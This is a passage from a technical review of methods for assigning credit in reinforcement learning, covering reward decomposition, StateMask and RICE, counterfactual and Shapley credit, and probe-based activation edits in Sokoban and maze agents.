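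Ant also provides a check on the learned links, because 84 of its 111 state features are unused. The method learned some false links to unused features of the next state, but none from unused features to the reward. It correctly found that all eight actions affect the reward, which includes a penalty for each one. When the researchers added random noise to the unused features during play, the agent's performance stayed the same, while agents trained with the other methods got worse. This closed-loop intervention confirms that the method had excluded those features from the policy. A harder test would include features that correlate with the reward without affecting it.

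The swimming robot shows how much the graph depends on the penalty for links from features to the reward. These are the results after a million steps, with the standard deviation over training runs:

| Penalty | Share of features linked to the reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 159 ± 25 |
| 0.000003 | 50% | 220 ± 102 |
| 0.000005 | 66% | 262 ± 94 |
| 0.00005 | 17% | 158 ± 90 |

The method found very different sets of causes in the same task. Choosing the penalty with the highest score is reasonable for training an agent, but it doesn't prove that the resulting links are true, especially when scores vary so much between runs.

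Even with the correct links, the predicted rewards show when a reward arises, which may be long after the decision that made it possible. If a robot picks up a key and later earns a reward for opening a door, the reward belongs to the step in which the door opens. Tracing the reward back to picking up the key also requires the links between states.

### Dividing the reward among several agents

When several agents work as a team, the return has to be divided among them as well as over time. *STAS*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, first divides the return over the steps and then uses Shapley values to divide each step's reward among the agents. This method assumes that the team's reward is the sum of the agents' individual rewards.

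Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, relax this assumption in a method called CAST. Their example is a medic whose support is essential to the attackers' success, which a simple sum doesn't describe well. In CAST, each agent has an unseen individual reward that depends on its own action and on some features of the shared state. A function g, which may be nonlinear, combines the individual rewards into a new number for each agent. These numbers add up to the team's reward in that step, and the team's rewards over all steps add up to the return. As in the single-agent method, masks show which features affect each agent's reward.

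The function g must be invertible, so that different individual rewards never produce the same set of numbers. Zhang, Du and colleagues state that the masks are identifiable under this and the usual causal assumptions. The individual rewards are identifiable only up to a transformation that always increases or always decreases, such as a logarithm. If the transformation decreases, an agent trained on the recovered rewards would learn to do the opposite of what helps.

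They also state that an increasing transformation of rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. This is true for a single choice whose reward is certain, but it can fail when rewards add up over time. Suppose one plan earns 3 and then 3, and another earns 0 and then 8. The second plan has the higher return, 8 against 6. If we replace each reward r with ln(1 + r), the first plan's return is about 2.8 and the second's is about 2.2, so an agent would prefer the worse plan.

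When a team's reward is the sum of its agents' rewards, we also can't determine from the team's returns how to divide credit between the agents. Adding a function of the shared state to one agent's reward and subtracting it from another's leaves the sum unchanged, but gives the two agents different reasons to seek or avoid that state. The masks or other assumptions therefore have to rule out the alternative divisions.

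Zhang, Du and colleagues report that CAST outperformed earlier methods in simple simulated worlds where agents move as particles. The full state was not available during training in these worlds, so they used the agents' observations instead, although the proof requires the full state.

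## Which decisions in an episode did the return depend on?

To find which decisions a return depended on, researchers change what the agent does at particular steps and measure how the return changes. Dividing the return into rewards doesn't show which earlier decisions led to them.

### The advantage of an action

The simplest measure is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage is the average effect of choosing a once instead of letting the policy choose, since Q(s, a) sets only the first action and V(s) sets none. For example, when the lamp in the gate task is lit, the agent goes through the gate and earns 0.8 on average. The detour earns 0, so its advantage is −0.8.

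Going through has an advantage of 0, because the agent would have done that anyway. Any choice that an agent always makes in a given state has an advantage of 0, even if the choice is vital. So to find out whether a decision matters, we have to look at how much lower the return would be under the alternatives.

The advantage also averages over everything that could happen later, including the agent's own later actions. Picking up a key has little advantage for an agent that rarely finds the door it opens. Because the average includes chance events, the advantage describes an action's average effect in a given state rather than its effect in a particular episode.

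### Steps where random actions do no harm

In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) search for the steps at which an agent's choice makes no difference to the return. They leave the agent unchanged and train a second network, the mask, which outputs 0 or 1 at every step. If the output is 0, the agent acts as usual. If it is 1, a random action replaces the agent's own. They train the mask to minimise the difference between the expected returns of the masked and unmasked agents, while requiring it to replace at least a set share of the actions. Without this requirement, the mask could reduce the difference to zero by never replacing any. The steps where the mask is least likely to replace the action count as the most important.

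In Pong, the mask replaces actions while the ball is flying towards the opponent, when the agent has time to spare, and keeps them as the ball approaches the agent's paddle. Unlike a TSCI mask, StateMask can distinguish these cases because it continues the episode after each random action and compares returns.

Across ten games, the masked agents' expected return differed from the original by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most. Cheng and colleagues then ran the opposite test, making the agent act randomly during the stretch of steps that the mask rated most important. The score for this test is

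log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d is the average change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the episode. The second term gives credit for causing a large change with a short stretch. StateMask scored higher than three other methods in every game.

One of the other methods ranks steps by their estimated value V(s). When Cheng and colleagues attacked a Pong agent at 10% of its steps, its win rate fell by 85 percentage points when they used StateMask to choose the steps, but by 0.4 points when they used the value estimates. This is probably because the value is high when the agent is about to score, and by then its next movement may make no difference.

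StateMask can miss important decisions. Cheng and colleagues note that a helpful step and a harmful one can offset each other, leaving the total return unchanged. Redundancy can also hide a decision's importance. If a driver has two chances to brake and needs only one, the mask can randomise either one without causing a crash, so one of the two will look unimportant.

The comparison with random actions also misses steps where a better action would have raised the return. Suppose one action at a step would double the return, but the agent's usual action there is no better than a random one. Replacing the usual action with a random one doesn't change the return, so the mask marks the step as unimportant.

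### Restarting training from the critical steps

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the mask to improve agents that have stopped learning. It simplifies the mask's training by assuming that, in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. Masking then cannot raise the expected return, so the mask can be trained to maximise the masked agent's reward plus a small bonus for each replaced action. This reduced training time by 16.8% on average, with similar fidelity.

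The assumption is safest for agents that already perform well, but RICE is meant for agents with room to improve. In an experiment for the original StateMask paper, maximising the masked agent's return explained poorly trained agents less faithfully than matching the original agent's return did.

RICE then continues the agent's training. Some episodes begin from the usual starting states and others from the most critical state of an earlier episode, and the agent gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. To test whether the choice of states matters, Cheng and colleagues also restarted episodes from randomly chosen states that the agent had visited. The final rewards were:

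| Task | Before | Random states | Critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Autonomous driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |

In the driving task, critical states led to a much larger improvement than random ones. For the hopping robot, the difference of 15 is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. Restarting only from critical states, as the StateMask article proposed, lowered the driving reward to 7.6, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

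These results show that the mask can find useful states for the agent to practise from. They don't measure how much the original return depended on each step, because a state can be critical even if the agent already handles it perfectly. Cheng and colleagues point out that restarting from such a state teaches the agent little.

### Moments that predict the return

Sometimes the only record of an agent is a video with a final score. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Deep State Identifier for this case. One network learns to predict the return from the frames, without the agent's actions as input. A second network gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. It is trained to keep as few frames as possible while keeping enough to predict the return and leaving the hidden frames useless for predicting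 it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in a grid of rooms where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. They also tested it on Pong and on the submarine game Seaquest. They report that the selected frames were useful for attacking agents and for improving them.

A frame can predict the return without containing a decision that affected it. In Pong, a frame that shows the ball past the paddle predicts the return well because the agent has already lost the point, and no action at that moment could have saved it. The decision that lost the point came several frames earlier, when the paddle could still reach the ball.

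Hiding a frame from the predictor also doesn't remove the moment from the game. Liu and colleagues explain that running the agent can't produce a true return for an incomplete sequence of frames, so they rely on the prediction network to generalise from complete videos. The method can help identify moments to examine, but finding out whether the agent's actions at those moments affected the return requires a test like StateMask's.

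### Small shifts and one learned cause

Replacing an action at random is a drastic change, especially for a robot that controls its motors continuously. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead add a small random number to each action:

executed action = Aₜ + δAₜ

Aₜ is the action the policy chooses, and δAₜ is a random shift drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The researchers made the spread of this distribution about as large as it could be without noticeably harming performance. After each shift, the episode continues from the new situation, so the agent can respond to the consequences.

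An episode with 200 steps and several variables contains far too many numbers to interpret one by one. The method, called nonlinear targeted causal reduction, therefore learns to summarise the episode in a model with only two variables, Y and Z. Y is the return, or the part of it under study. Z is a single cause, which a function τ computes from all the states and actions. A second function, ω, turns all the shifts in an episode into one shift of Z. The model assumes that Y is a linear function of Z plus independent noise:

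Y = αZ + b + noise

The functions have to satisfy a condition called interventional consistency. Suppose we add 0.1 to the torque at step 50. We could run many episodes with this shift and compute Z and Y from each. Or we could use ω to convert the shift into a change in Z, apply that change and predict Y with the small model. Both methods should give the same joint distribution of Z and Y. Training reduces the differences between the two distributions' means, variances and covariance over many different shifts. An extra penalty keeps the distribution of Z close to normal, because a flexible τ could otherwise match those quantities while giving Z an unusual distribution.

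τ adds up a separate contribution from each variable at each step, which keeps the result readable. A heat map can show, for instance, that an arm angle of 30 degrees at step 80 contributes positively and an angle of 60 degrees negatively. Because the contributions are separate, τ cannot directly represent a rule such as "swing now if the ball is high, but wait if it is low". With only one Z, the method combines everything that affects the return into a single score, even if an agent has several unrelated faults.

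### When is the learned cause unique?

If two different versions of Z fitted the data equally well, there would be no reason to believe either explanation. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact solution is unique, apart from a change of scale or a constant, under these conditions:

- Each state and action variable equals a function of its causes plus additive noise and any shift.
- The noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards.
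- The noise has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero, which is true of a normal distribution.
- Z has some effect on Y.
- The solution is exact for shifts of every size in every state and action variable.

The proof starts with the assumption that two functions both fit exactly, so their averages must agree under every shift. Each shift moves the noise distribution to a new position, so the difference between the two functions must average to zero at every position. With noise of the required kind, this is possible only if the difference is zero everywhere.

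The theorem doesn't guarantee that an exact solution exists. Kekić and colleagues constructed one family of models that has such solutions and generated ten random examples from it, each with nine possible causes. When they shifted all nine, the method recovered the correct functions.

The tests on trained agents, however, shifted only the actions. The last condition in the list therefore fails, and the theorem doesn't cover what the method learns about states. Suppose we add to Z a function of the pendulum's starting angle that averages to zero. Shifting the torque can't change the starting angle, so the average of Z stays the same under every shift, and the proof can't rule out the addition. The variances and the covariance still constrain Z, but here they carry information about how starting angles and returns vary together, as an ordinary regression would.

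The shifts change states later in an episode, so they provide some causal evidence about those states. But a shift in torque changes the pendulum's angle, its speed and the agent's next actions together, so it can't isolate the effect of the angle. To isolate that effect, an experimenter would have to move the pendulum directly in the simulator.

Even an experiment that shifts every variable can include only finitely many shifts. Kekić and colleagues conjecture that infinitely many solutions can reach zero loss if the shifts don't cover the full possible range.

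### The pendulum and the table-tennis robot

In the pendulum task, an agent applies a limited torque to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The agent loses reward when the pendulum is away from upright, when it moves fast and when the agent uses torque. Kekić and colleagues shifted the torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and used the rewards from the remaining steps as Y. For each of two trained policies, they ran 100 episodes with each of 100,000 sets of shifts.

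Policy A did better when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise. The average rewards for the two starting regions confirmed this. An earlier, linear version of the method did not detect this difference, because a linear function can only represent a steady rise or fall in the return as the angle increases.

The starting positions provide much stronger evidence for this finding than the action shifts alone. The environment draws them at random, so nothing else about the episode can influence them. The difference in average reward between left and right starts is therefore a causal effect of the starting position under this policy. Since the physics and rewards are symmetrical, the difference must come from the policy, which has learned to handle one side better than the other.

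But only the start is randomised. The starting position and the agent's actions determine the direction of the swing, so the comparison doesn't show whether swinging clockwise would also help a pendulum that started on the left.

According to ω, shifting Policy B's action, the torque, towards more negative values would raise the return, particularly for the later shifts. Kekić and colleagues examined the episodes and found that the policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then drove it through a full rotation to recover. A more negative torque at the top would counteract the tipping. The method supports this kind of claim best because the experiment changed the torque itself.

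The table-tennis robot is an arm with four joints and eight artificial muscles that has to return balls to a target across the table. The learned function gave a high score when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived. It gave low scores when the arm swung forward too early, and when the ball bounced close to the net or travelled towards the outer edge of the table. A separate check of 400 missed balls fits this pattern: more passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the outer side than on the inner side.

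The arm can't affect the ball before hitting it, so the agent's actions don't confound the link between the ball's path and the return. But a ball that bounces near the net may also differ in speed or height, and we can't tell from the scores which of these makes it difficult. The effect of the early swing is less certain, since the difficulty of the ball might be part of why the robot swings early. Delaying the swing on the same ball would test whether the timing itself affects the return.

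### Would this run have succeeded?

All the effects so far are averages over many episodes. After an accident, people usually ask about one episode, for example whether this crash would have happened if the driver had braked.

In the driving example, a hazard leads to a crash with probability 0.8 if the driver doesn't brake and 0.3 if the driver does. Suppose the driver met a hazard, didn't brake and crashed. Imagine 100 hazards of this kind, of which 80 end in a crash without braking and 30 with it. The answer depends on how these two groups overlap:

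| Assumption | Crashes with or without braking | Share of the 80 crashes that braking would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Braking never causes a crash | 30 | 62.5% |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 24 | 70% |
| The groups overlap as little as possible | 10 | 87.5% |

All three fit the same probabilities, just as both faulty lamps in the gate task did. Even a perfect experiment couldn't show which one is correct, because no one can both brake and not brake in the same situation with the same luck.

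Researchers therefore choose an assumption. A popular one is the Gumbel-max model, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed in 2019. It scores each possible outcome by adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the outcome's probability, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. For the counterfactual, the probabilities change with the action but the random numbers stay the same. The outcome can then change to another only if the new action raises the other outcome's probability relative to that of the outcome that occurred. Braking makes a crash less likely, so in this model it never turns a safe drive into a crash, and the answer is 62.5%.

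That assumption is reasonable for brakes, but less obviously so for a treatment that helps most patients and harms a few. We can't tell from the recorded outcomes whether it holds.

With a simulator, we could restore a saved state and run the other action. In a deterministic game, this shows what would have happened. If the game uses random numbers, reusing the random seed also produces an answer, but that answer can depend on irrelevant details of the program. For example, if braking makes the program draw one extra random number, every later event may use a different number.

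### An effect that passes through other people's decisions

An action's effect on a single episode may depend heavily on how other agents respond. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) study a simulation in which a clinician treats a sepsis patient with help from an AI system. In one episode, the clinician follows the system's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment fails. The researchers estimate that the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the recommendation and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation.

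The different treatment would have changed the patient's condition, and it would also have changed what the clinician and the AI system did afterwards. To separate the two, Triantafyllou and colleagues add a hypothetical case in which the original treatment stays, but all later decisions are the ones that would have followed the alternative:

| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
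|---|---|---|
| Original | As they were | 0 |
| Original | As after the alternative | 0.374 |
| Alternative | As after the alternative | 0.82 |

The first increase, 0.374 (45.6% of the total), is the effect that passes through the later decisions. The second, 0.446 (54.4%), is the effect that passes through the patient's condition.

How much of a drug's effect we credit to the patient's condition and how much to the clinician's response depends on which we change first. Suppose the drug works only in combination with a second drug, which the clinician gives later and only to patients who received the first. If we start by changing the later decision, the second drug alone does nothing. Adding the first drug then cures the patient, so we credit the whole effect to the patient's condition. If we start with the first drug instead, the patient is cured only when we also change the later decision,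 so we credit the whole effect to the clinician's response. The direct and indirect effects of a treatment that depends on aspirin have the same ambiguity.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the decision part among the agents. They divide the other part among the states according to how much knowing the chance events at each step would reduce uncertainty about the effect. This measures how informative a step is, so a step whose response to the treatment was completely certain could get no share even if the whole effect passed through it.

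The 0.82 also depends on an assumption. Triantafyllou and colleagues rank the possible states and assume that, for any given action, a higher draw of the chance variable never leads to a lower-ranked state. A model of this kind can fit any set of transition probabilities, so the assumption restricts only the counterfactuals. In the braking example, the assumption gives 62.5%, the same as the Gumbel-max model.

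### Skill and luck

A good return can follow from a good decision or from good luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) separates the two by comparing the return with the return expected given later information. If we learn after a drive that the road was icy, we can compare the driver's result with the average result on ice. The later information must not reveal anything about the agent's own actions. A crash, for instance, would not be a fair basis for comparison, because the driver may have caused it.

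*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) calculates credit for each action in a recorded episode. The method replaces some of the actions with choices from a baseline policy and reruns the episode. If the rerun takes the same action in the same state at the same step as the recording, it reuses the recorded result. Otherwise, it draws a new one. The method then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the recorded and rerun returns among the actions.

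Their test task has two branches. On the skill branch, the agent's last action decides whether it earns 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin decides. In a small version, the agent makes only two choices, both at random, and the coin lands immediately after the first. The baseline is the agent's own random policy. The rules above then give:

| Episode | Decision | Advantage | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
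| Skill branch, won | First | 0 | 0.125 |
| Skill branch, won | Last | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Luck branch, won | First | 0 | 0.25 |
| Luck branch, won | Last | 0 | 0 |
| Luck branch, lost | First | 0 | −0.25 |
| Luck branch, lost | Last | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of the first action is always 0, because a randomly acting agent earns 0.5 on average on either branch. But in the skill episode the agent made the right choice at the end, and the Shapley calculation gives the first action some credit for making that choice possible. Li and colleagues report that, of the methods they tested, only theirs gave the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. In the small version, this is true if we average the luck branch over wins and losses.

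In a single lucky win, the first action gets a credit of 0.25, twice what it gets in the skilful win, because choosing the luck branch did help given how the coin landed. The agent couldn't have known how it would land, so credit for what happened in one episode doesn't measure how wise the decision was.

How we treat chance events also affects the credit. Suppose an agent presses the left of two buttons and wins a coin flip that pays 1 or 0 regardless of the button. Under the rule above, pressing the right button would mean a new flip, so random presses would win 0.75 on average, and pressing left gets a credit of 0.25. If we instead assume that the coin would have landed the same way for either button, pressing left gets no credit. Li and colleagues prove that actions that are not causes receive no credit, but whether pressing left was a cause depends on which of these two models we choose.

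Li and colleagues note that their assumption restricts only the causal model that represents the task's probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. This is enough for training, because the credits preserve the optimal policy and the button's credit averages to zero over wins and losses. But when the credits are used to explain one episode, the assumption determines part of the answer.

The credits helped agents learn. In a 100-step version of the skill and luck task, several existing methods matched or beat the new method when the rewards had no added noise, but the new method outperformed all of them when the rewards were noisy. In another task, an agent had to choose correctly at every step of a chain while resisting a smaller immediate reward. Existing methods failed once the chain reached 15 steps, while the new method, combined with a way of replaying important episodes, learned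 on longer chains. It needed fewer episodes but no less total simulation, because it ran 16 alternative versions of each episode.

Better learning doesn't show that the credits for individual episodes are correct, since other causal models with the same averages could also support learning. The approach is easiest to apply to tasks with a limited number of distinct states. With camera images, a rerun would almost never return to exactly the same state after one action had changed, so nearly everything after that point would be sampled again.

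The baseline policy also has a large effect on how much credit each step gets. In Li and colleagues' small grid world, the agent needs 13 steps to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the baseline acted randomly, almost every step received similar credit, because a random agent could fail at any of them. When the baseline instead headed straight for the goal and ignored walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, because the baseline would have taken them too. Picking up the key and unlocking the door still received credit, in roughly equal amounts, although the key brings no immediate reward.

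## Does an agent use the information found inside its network?

Changing an agent's actions shows which actions affected its return, but not what inside the agent produced them. To find out, researchers study the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between observation and action. But activations can contain information that doesn't influence the agent's choices.

### Reading activations with a linear probe

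A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations. For each possible answer k, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

lₖ = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of activations and wₖ is the list of weights for answer k. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Researchers train the probe on recorded activations and leave the agent's network unchanged.

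In the gate agent's network, for example, a probe could identify the lamp's state perfectly from a unit that holds a copy of it but doesn't affect the action. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accordingly classifies decoding as evidence of association and edits to activations as interventions.

A probe may also track the wrong thing. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot policies, gives the example of training data in which the target object is always a red mug. A probe trained on that data to find the target might only detect red mugs.

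Even an accurate probe may not identify activations that affect behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares two probes, each of which explained about 79% of the variation in a different trait. Shifting the activations along one probe's direction changed the model's behaviour, but shifting them along the other's had no effect.

### Editing the plans of a Sokoban agent

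In Sokoban, one bad push can make a level unsolvable, so a good player has to look ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that had no built-in model of the game for trying out moves. Its recurrent network has three layers and runs through them three times per step. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board.

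Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from a square's 32 numbers, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of the four directions or "never". These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself, which suggests that the network, not the probe, computed the future moves. On the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

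To test whether the agent follows these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. There were 200 levels with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box. During play, the researchers added a probe's weights for the answer they wanted to the activations at a square:

g ← g + wₖ

They added the weights for "never" along the short route at every step. They also added the weights for the right direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had set off along it. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size. The success rates, in percent, were:

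| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random edits succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because any edit that diverts the agent from the short route can send it along the only other one. Their success rates also varied between the five sets of random vectors, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The evidence is clearest for box routes in layer 3, where random edits rarely worked. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, they added a direction only at the first square of the long route, but the plan decoded after four steps also followed that route.

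They also found that during training, the probes became accurate at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation. This is weaker evidence than the edits, because training improves many abilities at once.

### Single moves on harder levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the same kind of network on difficult levels that nobody had designed around two routes. They edited the activations just enough to raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level, and set the scores for the other answers to zero. They then measured how often the agent's action followed the edit:

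| What the probe predicts | Probe accuracy (F1, %) | Edits followed, average (%) | Edits followed, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The best-case figure is higher by construction because it counts a success if the agent follows any of the alternative directions without obviously ruining the level.

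Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for the agent's direction was fairly accurate, but edits based on it rarely changed the action. Bush and colleagues' edits to agent routes succeeded more than 90% of the time, but they edited several squares at once, and both routes led to a solution. Their success rate fell sharply when they left out the "never" edits. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, and they suggest that the activations for other squares still contradicted the edit. Their 7.1% success rate is therefore poor evidence that the agent ignores this information.

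Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found the plan without probes. Each layer of the network stores 32 numbers for each square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken over the whole board. The researchers identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as "path channels". A high value at a square in one of these channels typically means that a box or the agent will later move from there in the channel's direction. The network builds routes by extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet.

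Edits to the box channels could produce an alternative action in 86.3% of the game steps tested. Edits to the agent channels could do so in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the result for the agent channels was lower than for the box channels because the agent channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included steps where it was. Edits to channels that contain only the next move worked about 99% of the time, but these channels come just before the output, so this result is not evidence of planning.

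Finding information in a network also seems easier than showing what the information does. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research agents the trained Sokoban agent and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their results. The research agents recovered 76% of 11 findings on average. They recovered findings from probes more often than findings from interventions, and they missed that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends.

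### An earlier study of a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues edited an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. Like the CoinRun agents, it came from di Langosco and colleagues, who had trained it with the cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

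Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 in a middle layer, whose activations followed the cheese's position. They replaced these activations with ones from another maze and checked the agent's preferred action where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The preferred action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The same-place replacement is a more informative control than a random vector because the network produced the values used in both replacements. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mainly through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

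Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. But moving the cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also process the cheese's position elsewhere.

The direction of an edit can also affect the result. Subtracting the activations that the cheese normally adds made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, but adding them a second time had no effect. A researcher who had only added the activations could have wrongly concluded that the agent doesn't use them.

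### From choices to returns

The Sokoban and maze experiments show, by editing activations, that certain activations influence the agent's later choices. These experiments seldom measure how the edits affect the return, because the researchers count an edit as successful if the agent does what they intended, regardless of the reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it places on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses 0.1 per step. If it places four boxes and finishes the level in 30 steps, its undiscounted return is 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. If an edit makes it take a completely different route of 40 steps, the return only falls to 10. Another edit might get a box stuck and lower the return by more than 10, but it would count as a failure, just like an edit that did nothing.

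Bush and colleagues came closer to measuring returns in 200 levels that the agent normally can't solve. There, it pushes a box onto a target at the entrance to a corridor and blocks its own way in. Some edits let the agent solve these levels. In layer 2, adding the plan to step into the corridor worked very well, while adding the plan to push the box aside worked no better than a random edit. Since the researchers knew the right move in advance, these results show that a better plan can improve the outcome, but not how much the agent's own plans usually contribute.

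Researchers can estimate that contribution by removing the plans. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current observation. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels explains only part of the difference.

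In *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers shifted a robot policy's activations in the direction that reinforcement learning had moved them. In one set of tasks, half the full shift raised the success rate from 82.8% to 88.2%, but twice the full shift lowered it to 73.2%. A shift in the same direction can therefore help or harm, depending on its size.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied language-model agents that had to find a way around obstacles in a small grid world. A probe predicted which move was best given what the agent had seen so far. In 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, the probe was right but the agent chose a worse move. The reverse happened in less than 2% of states.

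Shifting the activations along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues then learned how activations normally change when the values of the available actions change, and edits based on that pattern influenced the agents' choices more reliably. In a simulated web shop, edits guided by the probe raised one model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452. The weak effect of the probe's direction therefore doesn't mean that value information can't influence the choice, because the best direction for reading information isn't necessarily the best one for changing it.

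### Edits that create unnatural activations

Like an unnatural image, an edit may put the network into a state that it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common edits often do this, even when they use only natural values. Suppose a network's natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius r around zero. The pairs (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre, so it lies outside the circle. Replacing 11 channels of the maze network while leaving the other 117 unchanged could create an unnatural combination in the same way.

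Such a state is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers. But it may activate a pathway that the network never normally uses, and this pathway could produce the expected behaviour. The edit would then seem to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in the agent's ordinary decisions. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training the edits to produce more natural activations.

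Random vectors of the same size as the probe's vector control for the size of the disturbance, but the probe's vector could activate a hidden pathway that random vectors miss. Bush and colleagues found that edits worked best at moderate strength, and they attribute the failure of strong edits to unnatural activations. The 2025 Sokoban study reduced the risk of unnatural activations by recomputing the erased channels from the current observation, which kept their values closer to those in training.

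Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers can detect the problem. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful edits had depended on them. An edit's distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether it had used a planted pathway. In a task about pronouns, edits that did so tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine edits were.

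A better test forces the later parts of the network back into their normal range and measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. The test worked well when individual units left their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of units was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on individual units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method in a grammar task, but Liu and Chen had barred that method from using the main genuine signal. Hidden pathways may therefore be rare for ordinary edits, although nobody has run this test on the Sokoban or maze agents.

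### Compensation by other parts of the network

Other parts of a network may also compensate for an edit, making the edited component seem less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model increased another layer's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traced part of this compensation to a small share of the neurons in later layers.

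According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), some components already oppose others in the intact model, so some apparent compensation may not be a response to damage. Suppose component A adds 3 to the score for an action, and component B always subtracts a third of whatever A adds. The total is 3 − 1 = 2. If we remove A, B's contribution also disappears and the total falls to 0. The score drops by 2, less than the 3 that A contributed, so B seems to have made up for part of the loss even though it followed the same rule throughout.

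A component's total effect includes compensation by other parts of the network, but its direct effect does not. For both measures, a small effect after removing the component is weak evidence that the agent doesn't use the information, as with redundant features of an observation.

An agent that acts over many steps can also compensate by planning again. In the 2024 Sokoban study, once the researchers stopped making edits that favoured a worse plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. It could do this because it still received the true board at every step. Bush and colleagues avoided this by repeating their "never" edits at every step. Their success rates therefore measure the effect of repeated edits, and a single edit at the start of the episode might have had much less effect.

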